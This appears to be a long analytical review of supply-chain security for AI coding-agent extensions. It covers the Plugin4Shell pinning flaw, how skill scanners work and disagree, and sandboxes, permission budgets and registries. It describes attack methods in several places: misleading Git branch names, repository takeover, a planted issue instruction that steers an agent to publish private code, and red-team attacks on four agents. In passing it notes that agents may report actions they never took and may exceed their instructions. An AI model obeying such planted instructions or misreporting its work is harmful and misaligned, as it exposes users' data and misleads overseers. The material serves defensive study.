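On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in four coding agents, which it named Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that Git had returned it. A repository's owner can give almost any name to a branch, which is a line of development that the owner can change at will. If a branch has the same name as a commit hash, Git can choose the branch when an agent asks for the commit. The agent then installs the branch's files and reports that it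 has installed the pinned version.

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot shared this fault. Gemini CLI had a different one. It fetched the right commit, but another ambiguous name could then cause it to install something else. To fix the fault in all four, the agent should use Git to check which commit is in the folder after fetching the files, and stop unless it matches the pin. Constantin writes that this takes one line of code.

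To use the flaw, an attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its original author or after a takeover. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest. For example, a plugin's author submits a harmless new version, and the marketplace reviews it and moves the pin to the new commit. When agents that already have the plugin try to fetch that commit, an author who has prepared a misleading branch can give them different files from the ones reviewed.

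AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex make this fetch in the background by default. The user may have installed the plugin months earlier and has nothing to approve when the malicious files arrive.

AIR somewhat overstates how many people were exposed. It says that anyone whose coding agent installs plugins from a marketplace is at risk, but Help Net Security also quotes AIR acknowledging that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. Attackers could therefore exploit the fault in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot only through plugins stored elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. AIR also describes the chain from takeover to malicious update as proven "end to end". It had working demonstrations against all four agents, but Help Net Security reports no use of the flaw against real users.

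### The vendors' responses

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September. The table shows the status on that date.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Position on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
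| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the installed commit, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub says its platform blocks the misleading names | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it is retiring | No fix planned |

GitHub's answer is reasonable for plugins that it hosts. But the researchers reply, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, where GitHub can't control the names. The researchers' argument is stronger because Copilot's documentation, as Digital Matters reports, describes a pinned install as immune to later branch changes, without relying on the host to forbid certain names. The remaining exposure could be small, since it is unknown how many Copilot users install plugins from other hosts,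 but the missing check would take little work to add.

Until it exists, companies that use Copilot can limit where plugins come from. GitHub's plugin reference says users can't redirect a marketplace that their organisation has set by policy. This helps only if the organisation knows which repositories the marketplace's entries point to.

Google directs Gemini CLI users to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't have the pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching to Antigravity removes this flaw but doesn't provide the protection of a working pin.

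Security teams track known vulnerabilities by public identifiers called CVE numbers, and Digital Matters found none for this flaw. It also found that Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but don't mention the pin check. Anyone using those notes to decide whether to update couldn't tell that the release fixed a security flaw. Codex's change log does mention its check.

### Whether Plugin4Shell was the first

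A flaw with the same gap between review and use was reported more than a year before Plugin4Shell, so AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is not literally true. Canyon Road, a security vendor, lists the earlier flaw as MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), from August 2025. It let someone change an MCP configuration after the user had approved it, and the changed version then ran each time the user opened the project. The study of renamed GitHub accounts also predates AIR's discovery by about two months.

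It may be true, more narrowly, that AIR found an early and unusually widespread failure of plugin pinning. Plugin4Shell affected four major agents at once and defeated the mechanism that was supposed to contain changes made after review. MCPoison, by contrast, concerned an approved settings file, and the problem with renamed accounts comes from how a code host reuses usernames.

### What a pin can establish

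A verified pin proves that the agent has installed the same files as the commit in the catalogue, but not that the files are safe or that anyone has read them. A marketplace that pinned AIR's landing-page skill would have preserved its misleading link. If an attacker publishes malicious files from the start, the pin locks in that version.

The table shows what a pin adds when the agent checks it properly.

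| Change after review | Effect of a verified commit pin | Further protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| New version from the publisher | Keeps the reviewed files until someone moves the pin | A reading of the changes before the pin moves |
| Takeover of the repository | Gives the old files or a failed installation | A check on the owner before a first installation or an update |
| Web page or remote server | None on the outside content | A saved copy of the page, or a limit on which addresses the agent can use |
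| Unpinned dependency | None on packages stored elsewhere | A lockfile with hashes, and a launcher that uses it |

Pinning therefore works best for extensions that contain everything they need, such as a skill with only instructions and no outside links.

A pin also moves some of the trust from the publisher to whoever updates the pin. If a marketplace's software automatically updates it to each new commit, users get little more protection than they would without a pin. They are better protected if a person compares each new commit with the last one, though the reviewer could still miss an innocent-looking web address.

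### The cost of delayed fixes

Pinning an extension to an old version stops it from changing, but also keeps its old faults. Lagermann's team pinned five MCP servers to exact commits, installed each from a lockfile and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their package lists never changed from the day of installation. But when the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security.

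Lagermann deals with this by checking the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updating any that are affected the next morning. A security company can probably keep that up, but someone who uses a dozen extensions at home is more likely to pin them once and forget about them.

Waiting a few days before accepting ordinary updates could be a reasonable compromise. Hijacked releases are sometimes online for only minutes or hours, and a user who waited would have avoided the Cyberhaven attack. That user would also have run for a few more days with any fault the updates repaired, though urgent security fixes could skip the wait. However, waiting helps only if somebody else finds the malicious change in the meantime, and attackers who build up installs for a long time before acting are relying on people to have stopped looking.

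Users who delay updates even briefly need to know which ones are urgent, which can be hard when fixes are silent, as Anthropic's was for Plugin4Shell. A developer who kept Claude Code at an older version for safety would also have kept the flaw that made plugin pins unreliable. Pinning a folder of plain instructions may block few security fixes. If an MCP server with 69 packages is pinned, someone needs to check for fixes regularly, or the risk from missing them will grow.

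## How extensions are inspected, and why counts of malicious ones differ

Pinning an extension protects users only if the pinned version was safe, and someone has to inspect it to find that out. Researchers and marketplaces have inspected tens of thousands of skills, and the share they report as dangerous or malicious ranges from 0.16% to 46.8%. Differences in methods and definitions probably explain much more of this range than differences in the skills studied.

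### What each method can observe

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill that uploads the file to an outside server whenever the agent edits a presentation, much like the copied skill with the "backup" script. The instructions alone describe a routine backup, and the script alone could belong to a legitimate backup service. The table shows what five inspection methods could find in this skill.

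| Method | What it could observe here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A script that sends a file to an outside address | Whether the task calls for the upload, and any harm that no rule describes |
| Program analysis | The edited file passing from the instructions to the script and then to the network | Content that arrives only at run time, and instructions it translates wrongly |
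| A language model reading the files | A "backup" to a server unrelated to the user | Anything outside the files it reads |
| Repository history | A step that the original project doesn't have | Harm that was there from the start, and skills with no public repository |
| A sandbox run | The upload, if the test edits an existing presentation | Anything the test doesn't trigger |

Pattern rules search for known signs of danger, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues tested their rules on 200 hand-labelled skills. The rules found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills, but only 71.4% of their flags were correct, partly because they flagged reading environment variables, which harmless programs also do. Adding a language model to review the flags raised the share that were correct to 86.7% but lowered the share of vulnerable skills found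 to 82.5%.

Antivirus software mostly looks for malware that is already known. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, flagged none of the 91 malicious tasks in *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use third-party skills.

Program analysis traces how data moves through code. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a skill's written instructions by having a language model translate each one into operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file or sending data. Their scanner combines these with the operations in the skill's scripts, so it can follow data, such as a presentation, from the instructions to an outside server. It then applies fixed rules to assess the path based on where the data came from, how sensitive it is and what the skill can do with it. The model correctly translated over 92% of the steps in a hand-labelled set. The scanner can still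 miss part of a path if the model mistranslates a step or the list lacks an action.

A language model can judge whether an upload suits a skill's purpose, but its answers vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran theirs three times on the same skills, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical. Many scanners combine a model with fixed rules. The security company Snyk used one of these for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026). On the ClawHub marketplace, a language model issues the final verdict after considering the results of three scanners, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

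A skill's repository can show whether the skill's behaviour is normal for its project. A skill that reads cloud credentials may look alarming by itself but unremarkable in a project for managing cloud servers. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check on thousands of flagged skills.

A sandbox run records what happens when an agent uses a skill. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a system that records the agent's completed and blocked actions, processes, system calls, network traffic and file changes. The system keeps these records separate from the agent's own account, because an agent may report doing something it never did. A run that shows no harmful behavior is still weak evidence that the skill is safe, because the test may not trigger the harmful step.

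*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) reduces this problem by identifying a skill's suspicious parts, then creating tasks and files meant to make them run, though the tester must still suspect the right part. Disguised malicious skills can pass install-time scanners. *MalSkills* (2026) reports finding 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three marketplaces that already scanned their listings.

### SkillProbe's check of documentation against code

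*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences between what a skill's documentation says and what its code does. For a skill *s*, let D(*s*) be the set of capabilities its documentation declares and C(*s*) the set its code implements. Each capability pairs a resource with a kind of access, such as (notes, write). One agent extracts D(*s*) from the documentation, another extracts C(*s*) from the code, and a third puts both into the same terms so that software can compare them.

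| Result | Relation | Example for a note formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Match | D = C | Both cover reading and writing notes |
| Over-declared | D contains C and more | The documentation also mentions uploading notes, but no code does it |
| Under-declared | C contains D and more | The code also uploads notes, but the documentation doesn't mention it |
| Mixed | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | The documentation adds calendar access, and the code adds an upload |

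The comparison covers all of the documentation, whereas Pandey and colleagues compared only the allowed-tools list with the files. A skill whose documentation and code have nothing in common would be the worst mismatch, yet it fits none of the four definitions.

SkillProbe infers a skill's behaviour from its code, without running it. If a skill has no scripts, there may be little to compare. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, so this check is probably less informative for the majority, which have none.

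Guo and colleagues combined the check with searches for malicious patterns and dangerous combinations of skills, and audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The audit approved 247 (9.9%) with no findings and another 59.8% with minor ones. The other 30.4% received a "conditional" verdict, meaning they had low-risk discrepancies or needed manual review. They conclude that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, which is harsh given that the audit approved nearly 70%.

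The verdicts also depended heavily on the model. Guo and colleagues gave the same 20 skills to eight models, and the share of conditional verdicts ranged from 5% with GPT-5.2-Codex to 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 10% with Nex-N1, the model they used for the full audit. A stricter model might have put far more of the 2,500 skills in the conditional group. The comparison had no human verdicts, so it can't show which model was right.

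### What the published rates count

The next table compares the main published figures. Those near the top are counts of warnings, while those near the bottom are mostly counts of skills that people confirmed as malicious.

| Source | Skills examined | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace scanners, in Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | A flag from the marketplace's scanning | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% |
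| Guo and colleagues | 2,500 popular ClawHub skills | A conditional verdict | 30.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, survey | 31,132 from two catalogues | Any of 14 vulnerability patterns | 26.1% |
| The same survey | The same skills | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | A critical finding | 13.4% |
| The same report | The same skills | Malice confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
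| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub | Malice confirmed by tests and manual audit | 627 (0.95%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 from ClawHub | The marketplace's automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | Malice confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |
| Liu and colleagues, later study | 98,380 from two catalogues | Malice confirmed by running and review | 157 (0.16%) |

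Liu and colleagues flagged 26.1% of skills for patterns that could lead to harm, whatever the skill's author intended. About half of the 8,126 flagged skills had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency with no fixed version. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, almost every skill that named dependencies had this fault, so counting it can raise a study's total considerably.

The survey's 5.2% refers to the 1,619 skills that contained a high-severity pattern, which the paper describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent. But the researchers set each pattern's severity in advance, without considering why a particular skill contained it. When they reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, only 23 (26%) showed clear signs of malice. The same share of all 1,619 would be about 430 skills, or 1.4% of the sample. Even that is probably too high, because the 87 were the most suspicious.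 On the other hand, 17.3% of the skills in the original crawl had already disappeared, and marketplaces or users may have removed some of those because they were malicious.

Snyk's report covers every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh. Of these skills, 13.4% had at least one critical finding, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Suspicious downloads were the most common, found in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. They can include a file from an unfamiliar GitHub user, which may well be harmless.

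The report also gives a figure of 36.8%, but describes it inconsistently, once as the share with an issue of any level and once as the share with an issue of "another severity level". If the second description is right, the share with any issue could be as high as 50%.

The 76 confirmed cases are Snyk's most reliable figure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the true total is higher, and they didn't have time to review every flagged skill. The critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the 76 and flagged none of the 100 popular skills. The high detection rate is nearly circular, since the team found the 76 by reviewing skills that its detectors had flagged. Finding no false alarms among 100 skills is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more than 100 wrongly flagged skills across ClawHub.

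Rates also depend on the unit counted. Snyk counted a malicious skill again if someone republished it under a different author or name. The 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* came from 50 accounts. On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of skills had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. A repository with many skills has more chances to trigger a scanner, so the higher figure doesn't mean greater danger.

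### How often scanners agree

Counts also differ because scanners often flag different skills. Koc and colleagues ran three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills: VirusTotal; a static analyser that applies pattern rules; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses rules and a language model to look for risky instructions and capabilities. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total tested.

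No two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags. Agreement between pairs was only slightly above chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.045 and 0.082. The overlap was low partly because some scanners flagged far more skills than others. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills and static analysis 6.6%, so even if SkillSpector had flagged everything static analysis did, they would have shared only 13.5% of their combined flags. VirusTotal and static analysis are better evidence of disagreement, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but shared only 6.5% of their combined flags.

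Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners' results differ because they check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. But SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub called suspicious. It also gave its highest risk score, 100, to a skill that ClawHub rated clean. That skill openly uses the user's login token to copy meeting notes to their computer. Both results can be right, because SkillSpector's score describes the skill's access, while ClawHub's rating describes whether ClawHub considers it acceptable.

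The explanation is plausible, but the study can't show which scanner was right, because the final verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. The researchers also work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have some interest in presenting the scanners' disagreement as specialisation rather than error.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human review, which is a broader test than whether the skill was malicious.

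| Scanner | Share of its flags the reviewers supported | Share of the reviewers' flags it found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result from all three scanners was fairly weak evidence that a skill needed no review. The percentages apply to a pool of only 276 skills, chosen because their current files exactly matched an archive from March. The rates for ClawHub as a whole could be quite different.

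### How repository context changes the verdicts

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners were raising many false alarms by examining skills in isolation. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They found 12 working credentials that authors had left in their skills, and 121 skills open to repository takeover.

The marketplaces' own rates gave some reason for suspicion. ClawHub's 46.8% is higher than the rate of either of its two scanners (36.2% for VirusTotal and 41.9% for its own), so ClawHub probably counts any skill that either one flagged. The researchers also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

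To see what context would change, the researchers selected skills flagged both by Cisco's open-source scanner, at high or critical severity, and by their own analysis with GPT-5.3. This gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They excluded ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub repository to consult, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. They sampled 3,000 of the remaining pairs and were able to download 2,887.

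A language model then read up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's README file, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill suited the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. The skill's subject matched the project's at least moderately in about 72% of cases, but code similarity was medium or high in only 38.5%.

The researchers combined this judgement with the project's age, activity and popularity in a score out of 100. Only 121 pairs (4.2%) scored below 40, which indicates a poor fit or an immature project. The researchers classed 15 pairs (0.52%) as still suspicious.

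That 0.52% is a share of the 2,887 sampled pairs, all of which two scanners had already flagged, not of the 238,180 skills. It counts only the 15 cases in which the skill fitted its project, but the project itself looked suspicious and was not a security tool. This narrow definition would probably exclude a harmful skill added to an ordinary project, although a user might have more reason to worry about it.

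Two researchers checked the result by hand on 20 repositories, and both judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. This supports the view that false alarms are common, but finding no malicious cases in a sample of 18 is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 15%. Holzbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

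The study's evidence that scanners overcount malicious skills is therefore much stronger than its evidence that only 0.52% of flagged skills are dangerous. Its method could still help marketplaces decide which flags to review first, since each check cost about one US cent.

### False alarms when malicious skills are rare

Even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if very few skills are malicious. Suppose that 0.16% of skills are malicious, and that an imagined scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 skills:

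- 160 are malicious, and the scanner flags 152 of them.
- 99,840 are benign, and the scanner flags 4,992 of them.
- The scanner raises 5,144 alarms, of which 152 are right.

About 3% of the alarms (152 of 5,144) are correct. The scanner is still useful, because only 8 of the 94,856 skills it passes are malicious. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 12,000. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy examined the alarms, about 37% of those it confirmed would be correct. In practice, the two checks may make the same mistakes, which would lower that share.

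In Liu and colleagues' search for malicious skills, 3.7% of the skills flagged by the first screening turned out to be malicious, which is close to the imagined scanner's rate.

For the same reason, results on a balanced test set don't carry over to a marketplace. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. Their results imply that it flagged roughly 24% of the benign skills. If it performed the same on ClawHub, where the team confirmed 0.95% of skills as malicious, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The benign skills in the test may have been harder to judge than most, in which case the scanner would do better on ClawHub.

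The 0.16% in the example comes from the 157 cases that Liu and colleagues confirmed. It is only a lower bound, mainly because they never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. If one in a thousand of those were malicious, there would be 94 more cases, an increase of 60%. The count also leaves out private skills and any that disappeared before the crawl.

A higher true rate of malicious skills would make alarms more reliable, but perhaps not reliable enough to act on without review. If the rate were 1%, about six times the confirmed share, 16% of the imagined scanner's alarms would be correct.

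## Limiting what an installed extension can do

Inspection will miss some harmful extensions, and a safe one can become harmful after an update. Limits on what a running extension can do protect the user in both cases, even if nobody has noticed the problem. How strong these limits are depends largely on what enforces them. An online service can refuse a request that exceeds a token's scope regardless of what the model does, but a condition in SKILL.md, like those SkillScope writes, works only if the model follows it.

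### Enforced permission manifests

A permission manifest lists what an extension may do, so that a harness or operating system can block everything else. Pirch and colleagues suggest one for agents, modelled on mobile app permissions. A skill would declare the permissions it needs, such as reading files, running a shell, sending messages or calling other tools, and the user would be asked to approve them. The harness would then check each tool call against the list, so a weather skill could fetch a forecast but not open private mail.

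A declaration in the manifest limits an extension only if the harness enforces it. Suppose a note formatter's manifest lists network access as unused. If the harness starts the formatter's script as an ordinary process, the script can still connect to the internet. To prevent this, the harness has to start the script in an environment without a network. It uses the manifest to determine which access to withhold.

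A harness can't reliably determine which extension's text led to a tool call. A manifest is therefore easier to apply to a whole session, or to a separate agent that runs one skill, than to the skill's instructions.

*AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, warns that a skill loses its manifest when someone moves the skill to another platform. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a common manifest that would survive the move, but each platform would still have to enforce it.

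### Why a shell permission defeats finer ones

Separate permissions for reading files, using the network and reading credentials don't restrict a skill if its manifest also lets it run any shell command. One command can read a file, find a password in an environment variable and send both to a website, and the harness detects only a permitted use of the shell. Permission to run any Python program has the same effect.

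Users often grant broad permissions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything; in the second, about half had. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

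A rule that allows only one named command is safer, but not enough on its own. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill could change where the computer looks for programs, so that a trusted command starts a different program. Finer permissions work only if something beneath the shell enforces them on every program the shell starts.

### Sandboxes and what current agents enforce

An operating-system sandbox can limit which files and network addresses an extension's processes reach, whatever command started them, but only if those processes run inside it. IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, isolates tools and limits them to a workspace and a list of web addresses, but it doesn't isolate tools that come through an MCP server. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for OpenClaw, closes most such gaps by running the whole agent in a container.

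Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on these two agents, as well as on OpenClaw itself and Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. Each attack started from a fresh copy of a virtual machine, and a monitor in the operating system recorded what happened. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Attacks aimed at | Number | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
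|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool interface | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The sandbox | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The results for sandboxes are encouraging. OpenClaw, which doesn't use one by default, failed all five tests in that row, while the other agents failed two in total. Nanobot had a perfect score, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default.

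The totals are less useful for comparing the agents. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. NemoClaw let 11 attacks through but stopped the theft of stored credentials and requests to arbitrary websites, which matter more to most users than a tampered log. An attack could make any of the four agents message people it had no reason to contact. A filter on network addresses would probably not prevent that, since the message can go through the same service the agent uses to reply to its user.

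### Narrow and short-lived tokens

The service a connector uses can enforce the limit through the access token. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but with a broad access token, GitHub's MCP server gives it about 40, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. GitHub already offers apps a narrower token, which expires after an hour and works only for named repositories and permissions. A thief could still misuse that token within its limits until it expired.

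An hour of access may also be more than the agent needs. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and must briefly edit a second. A fixed allow-list or sandbox would let the agent edit the second file for the whole run. The paper's prototype, PORTICO, grants access to that file when the agent reaches the step that needs it and withdraws access afterwards. The agent can request only access that the task's rules already allow.

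*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes permissions for exact values, so that a request to pay a bill would authorise only one amount to one account, not payments in general. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a system must work out the limit from ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user meant.

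### A budget for extra access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* combines short leases with a budget. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials and charges the agent for each minute it holds extra access:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

The sum covers every borrowed permission. In the paper's example, the weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, in this case all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It is 1.5 when the session has one part and 3 when it has two. The issuer never grants the third, even if the agent has since given up the access that brought in the other two,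 because private data may still be in its context.

A simulated coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. To fix a failing build, the agent reads the code for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both permissions. This uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

In a second simulation, a public issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The issuer refuses both of the agent's attempts to publish. It also combines the agent's requests for 22 more repositories, so the owner gets one prompt instead of 22.

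The issuer's limits apply whether or not the model follows its instructions. Over any period, the agent's extra access, measured as weight multiplied by minutes, can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any increases the owner approved. In this example, that is at most 900 units in an hour. This measure is a poor guide to harm, though, since an agent can copy a file in seconds.

The design comes with an illustrative simulation, but nobody has yet tested it on a working agent. The researchers don't know whether models would choose cheaper actions when shown the costs. The guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. A skill's script on a developer's laptop can open her files without going through an issuer, so the design would need a sandbox beneath it to help with local extensions. The ban on combinations would also block some legitimate work, such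 as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception.

### Approving single actions

Many harnesses ask the user to approve risky actions one at a time. The usual objection is approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. The proposal for a privilege budget cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the source of that figure, gives no sample size, period or breakdown by type of action. Anthropic later reported 97%.

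Neither figure shows that users approved anything harmful. If 93 of every 100 prompts are for safe commands, a perfectly careful user will approve 93%. An approval rate also doesn't show how long people looked at a prompt or how many of the actions involved extensions.

The study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Testers rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of the fall, although people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, though rejecting a plan can just mean asking for changes. A few prompts about important decisions may therefore protect users better than a prompt for every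 command.

In auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

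The classifier has a particular weakness with skills. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to keep the agent or a malicious web page from persuading it. Those calls include the text of a script the agent writes and runs, but not the text of one that came with a skill. On this description, the classifier would judge the command to run a skill's script without seeing the code.

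### Whether models can set the limits

Asking the model to decide what access each task needs would spare the user that work. AuthBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, tests whether models can do it. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), it asks coding agents to write a file-access policy for a task, then scores whether the policy allows enough access and whether it allows too much. (*Beyond OAuth* uses the same name for an unrelated benchmark.) *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* summarises AuthBench as finding that even leading models withhold access that a task requires while granting access that it doesn't. A general instruction to be stricter would therefore not be enough, because it could remove more of the necessary permissions along with the unnecessary ones.

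*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tries to train a main agent directly to choose which tools and files to give each subagent when delegating parts of a task. A record of a successful run shows which files a subagent opened, but not which ones it needed. The researchers get that information from agent skills, whose instructions often name the tools and files for each step.

Their method works as follows:

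1. A language model reads a skill and writes a realistic task, with a step-by-step procedure for completing it.
2. A teacher agent follows the procedure, delegates some steps, and states the tools and files that each subagent may use.
3. A judge model checks the result, the permissions and the use of the skill. It never sees the procedure.
4. The researchers train a smaller model on the runs that pass, with the procedure removed, so that the model must work out the permissions from the task.

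Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed. The researchers then tested the trained models on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. The table gives the results for the larger of two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Trained with permissions removed from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
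| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |

The last column is good evidence that the examples of permissions caused the improvement, because the same runs without them made the model worse. In one task, the original model gave an image-analysis subagent a whole folder and three tools. The trained model gave it three files and one tool, and still completed the task.

At 59.5% file precision, roughly four in ten file permissions were still unnecessary. Precision doesn't count permissions the model wrongly withheld, although the higher completion rate suggests that this wasn't a serious problem. The test used no hostile skills. A hostile skill could describe an upload as an essential step, and a model that had learned to give each step the permissions it needs might allow it. A harness that uses this method should therefore treat the model's choice as a request and check it against limits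 the model can't change.

### Signed releases and registry rules

A publisher can sign a release with a secret key, and an installer can use the matching public key to reject files that someone else has altered. Unlike a pin, a signature check accepts new versions from the same publisher. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, and anyone who steals the key can sign malware.

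OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), version 0.5 of an early-stage project, recommends that registries sign skills and reject unsigned ones. It also recommends sandboxes, manifests that grant only the access a skill needs, fixed hashes for dependencies, and a public log of every release and deletion. No marketplace has to follow these recommendations. Some of the sample code is weaker than the advice. The signature check reads a single file, so it would miss a change to a script elsewhere in the skill's folder. A sample skill for Claude Code is marked as sandboxed in a field that the Agent Skills specification doesn't define, so this is another declaration that nothing enforces.

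Shen and colleagues note that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or protect their content from changes. The official MCP registry, still in preview, fills part of this gap. According to its documentation, publishers must prove through a GitHub account or a web domain that they own the name they publish under. This stops a stranger from publishing under a company's own domain, but not from registering a similar domain and publishing under that.

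The MCP Registry leaves scanning server code to others. Its *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and says that it removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Publishers can't change a version's details after listing it, but those details may point to a remote server whose behaviour can still change. According to the registry's *Package types* page, publishers can identify a container image by its hash, but the registry also accepts an ordinary version label.

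A listing in the official registry is evidence of who controls a name, but of little else. Anthropic (2026) has a separate policy for its own directory, which covers both MCP servers and skills.

### Allow-lists, inventories and removal

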